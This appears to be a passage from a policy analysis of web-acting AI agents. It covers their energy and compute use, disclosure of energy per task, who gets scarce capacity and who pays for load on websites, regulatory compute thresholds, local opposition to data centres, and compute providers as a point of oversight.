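The elasticity probably varies a lot between tasks. The number of insurance claims should hardly change as agents get cheaper, because claims depend on events such as floods. But a tenant who now compares insurers once a year might let a nearly free agent do it every night. Developers also may not pass on all the savings. Spencer and Singh observe that competition and users' expectations push companies to use bigger models than a task needs.

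### Electricity, tokens and spending

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025, 17% more than the year before. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects about 950 TWh in 2030, or around 3% of the world's electricity. BloombergNEF's *Data Center Power Demand Is Set to Surge, Raising New Climate Challenges* (2026) forecasts 2,354 TWh by 2035, about 7% of world demand.

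Token volumes are growing much faster than electricity use. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) cites an estimate that AI providers process 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about five billion a second. Google alone handled 1.2 billion a second. Both totals had been growing about tenfold a year, while global inference capacity grew about 3.4-fold. If that continued, the ratio of demand to capacity would nearly triple each year, and even a tenfold surplus of capacity would disappear in a little over two years.

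That comparison is rough because nobody outside the companies knows which models process the tokens. A token in a small model's search summary counts the same as a token from an agent that uses more compute per token, so growth in tokens may overstate growth in compute.

Companies break down their compute figures only by broad purpose, if at all. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI's capacity rose from 0.6 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2024 to 1.9 GW a year later. OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 for research and training and the other half for inference. Spencer and Singh write that AI's overall energy use has already shifted decisively to inference. Both can be true if other companies mostly run models instead of training them, and Epoch AI thinks most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI.

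Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, equal to 55% of its revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Estimates of its future commitments based on the same stock market filing differ. Forlini (2026) puts them at up to $567 billion in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, while Mowshowitz (2026) puts them at roughly $800 billion in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

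None of these figures covers web-acting agents alone. Spencer and Singh point out that the companies that have published their energy use per prompt haven't said how they will divide their planned capacity between training, video, agents and other work. They calculate that ten billion AI queries a day, about as many as all internet searches, would use only 3.6 TWh a year, even at a generous 1 Wh each. Most of the new capacity must therefore be for something other than simple chat. Some of it could plausibly be for agents, but the calculation doesn't show how much.

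### A hypothetical 100 million tasks a day

Suppose people gave web-acting agents 100 million tasks a day. That would be ten for each of Muse's accounts, so it is an illustration and not an estimate of current use. The average power demand is

average power = tasks per day × energy per task / 24 hours

| Energy per task | Where the figure comes from | Average power | Share of data centres' 2025 electricity |
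|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 Wh | AutoWebGLM, measured, chips only | 0.6 MW | 0.001% |
| 42 Wh | LASER, estimated, including a share of server and cooling | 175 MW | 0.3% |

Both per-task figures come from Krupp and colleagues, with the benchmark total divided by all 2,350 Mind2Web tasks. If AutoWebGLM uses 0.25 Wh per task, the more likely figure, average power demand would be about 1 MW.

The 300-fold range compares a measurement of a small agent with a rough estimate for a large one, so it isn't a margin of error around one product. To narrow it, outsiders would need to know how many tokens a commercial agent processes per task, how many come from a cache, how much energy each kind of token takes, and how often the agent has to start again. To estimate total demand, they would also need the number of tasks.

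At 100 million tasks a day, agents would use less than 1% of the world's electricity even at the higher figure of 42 Wh per task, so the missing data hardly matter for global supply. They would matter much more if agents became as common as search. Ten billion tasks a day would use about 0.5 TWh a year at 0.14 Wh each, but 153 TWh at 42 Wh, nearly a third of what all data centres used in 2025.

### Should developers report tokens and energy per task?

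Krupp and colleagues want benchmarks to report energy use alongside accuracy, and suggest showing users the estimated carbon emissions of each task. The IEA also calls for more systematic disclosure, so that planners can make better forecasts.

Energy per token would be misleading on its own, as AutoWebGLM showed. A useful report would give the energy and tokens used per completed task on a standard set of forms, the success rate, and whether the energy total includes cooling. Carbon emissions depend too much on location for a fair comparison between agents. With the figures Krupp and colleagues use, a 42 Wh task causes about 0.8 grams of emissions in Norway, 19 in the United States and 34 in Australia.

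Developers could object that competitors would learn how large their models are and how efficiently they run. A figure averaged over a whole benchmark reveals less than a figure per token, and a regulator could see the details in confidence. Developers could also tune an agent to the benchmark, so auditors would occasionally need to compare the results with real use.

Reporting energy use to users may not change much. At an assumed 15 cents per kWh, 42 Wh costs less than one cent, and few people would give up an hour's help to save that. Grid planners would benefit more, but they need to know how much capacity each developer expects to use for agents, training and other work. Investors have a similar interest. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, argue that the US financial regulator should require more operating data from Anthropic,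 whose filing will set a precedent for other AI companies.

### Who gets scarce capacity, and at what price?

Agents use up capacity faster than chats do because their inputs are longer. Epoch AI estimated that if the world's newest Nvidia chips all ran the open model Kimi K2.6, they could produce 20 billion output tokens a second with inputs of 8,000 tokens, six billion with 25,000, and 500 million with 128,000. Calls in the 20-step form example average nearly 18,000 input tokens.

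Epoch AI expects that a shortage would raise the price of the largest models and lead everyday users to move to smaller ones. Anthropic has already reduced quotas at peak hours and encouraged people to work at other times. Spencer and Singh say shortages of high-end memory may last until at least the end of 2027.

Rationing by price directs the best models to the work that customers will pay the most for, such as programming. The people with the most at stake in a form may not be able to pay for those models. An applicant for food benefits could end up with a small model that misreads a payslip, while a company uses a large one to compare hotel prices. Epoch AI counters that small models improve so quickly that they soon match today's best, so the disadvantage may be temporary.

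Price controls would probably make the shortage worse by discouraging investment. A public agency could instead pay for its applicants to use capable agents, or simplify its forms so that a small model can complete them. Off-peak discounts would suit many web tasks, since an agent could prepare a tenant's claim overnight and ask for approval in the morning.

### Who pays for the load on websites?

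A single claim takes an insurer little computing, but comparison shopping can take much more. A person might look at three insurers. If an agent opens ten pages at each of 30 insurers and the tenant buys one policy, the other 29 have served 290 pages without making a sale.

Site operators can limit requests, charge for them, or offer a direct interface that replaces many page loads with a few calls. But the operator pays to build the interface, while the agent's developer gets much of the saving. In Steiner and colleagues' simulated shops, the interface saved roughly 100,000 tokens per task, worth about a dollar at GPT-6 Astra's standard input price before any discount for caching. Developers could therefore pay shops for good interfaces and still save money.

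Charging every agent a fee would also cause problems. Large developers could negotiate bulk rates that small ones couldn't get, and a shop could set its fee high enough to keep rivals' agents out. Fees are hardest to justify on government websites, where the law often requires people to file a form and some may use an agent because they can't complete it alone.

### Do training thresholds miss risks that grow with use?

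Some AI laws apply their strictest duties to models trained with a great deal of computation. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. California's 2025 law on frontier models sets its threshold at 10²⁶.

Inference can exceed these amounts quickly. At the estimated 444 billion calculations per token for GPT-4, a 20-step form with 355,000 input tokens takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁷ calculations. At 100 million forms a day, the agents would pass 10²⁵ calculations in about 15 hours, or in about a week if caching avoided all the repeated processing. None of this computation counts towards the training threshold, however many people the agents serve.

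Training compute is still very useful as a regulatory trigger because the developer knows it before release. It also gives a rough indication of what a model can do, and some dangers, such as help with weapons, depend more on ability than on the number of users. But an agent that fills in forms can also do harm by repeating a mistake, and a model trained with compute well below the threshold could enter the wrong income on thousands of applications.

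A threshold for inference compute would be a poor remedy because it would cover an inefficient agent that checks the weather but not an efficient one that signs tax returns. Regulators could instead use the number of people an agent serves and the kind of actions it takes. EU law already partly allows this, because the Commission can classify a model as posing systemic risk on grounds other than compute, including its number of users.

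### Local consent to data centres

More agents mean more data centres only if local communities allow companies to build them. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that US voters favoured limits in 40 of 41 local contests on 3 November 2026. They approved 27 measures against data centres, including five full bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month moratoriums, and rejected 13 in favour of them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review requirement.

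Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, lists electricity costs, local control and the speed of expansion among voters' concerns. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, adds pollution to the list and notes that Black environmental organisers had fought such projects for years. The fear of higher bills is reasonable but not always correct. The IEA finds that new demand can raise prices where a grid needs new power plants and lines, but can lower them where it has spare capacity.

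The votes are strong evidence of opposition in those towns but weaker evidence of opposition nationally, because measures tend to reach the ballot where a project is already controversial. Nine of the 40 results were non-binding. The votes' effect on supply depends on whether companies can build elsewhere. In Grove City, Ohio, voters must now approve any development that uses more than 20 MW. A data centre built for the hypothetical 175 MW would need their approval, while agents using 0.6 MW would fit in a small part of an existing building.

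Other obstacles may delay construction more. Spencer and Singh report waits of two to three years for transformers, about five for gas turbines, and up to ten for a grid connection in many places. Local opposition also blocked or delayed an estimated $98 billion of investment in US projects in the second quarter of 2025 alone.

The argument for a local veto is that neighbours bear the noise, water use and possible price rises, while people all over the world use the agents. The main argument against it is that projects may move to communities with less power to refuse. Charging data centres for the grid upgrades they cause would address one of the voters' main complaints wherever the centres are built. Residents could also better judge a project if its owner had to say what the capacity was for.

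### Compute providers as a point of oversight

Regulators could also work through the companies that own the chips. Epoch AI reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. A duty on a few large companies would therefore reach most major developers, including those that publish nothing about their agents.

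Data centres are hard to hide, and their owners already meter electricity and bill customers. These owners could verify who rents large amounts of capacity, report total energy use and inference, and cut off a customer in an emergency if a court or regulator ordered it. They may be a better source of energy statistics than developers, who often rent their chips and may not know how much electricity the cooling uses.

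A compute provider knows much less about what an agent does. Its meters show that a customer's chips are busy, but not that an agent has entered "burst pipe" on a claim. To find that out, the provider would have to read the customer's data, which would be a serious intrusion and would expose developers' secrets to companies that often compete with them. Amazon, for example, sells compute to Anthropic, runs its own shopping agent and blocks Meta's. It would have an obvious conflict of interest if it could inspect or suspend rivals' agents.

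Small agents could also avoid this kind of oversight. Krupp and colleagues ran AutoWebGLM on an RTX 3090, a graphics card sold for gaming computers, so a fraudster wouldn't need to rent a data centre to file false claims. Compute providers are well placed to report totals and identify large customers, but developers, deployers and site operators are better placed to deal with mistakes and fraud on individual forms because they can see what the agent entered.
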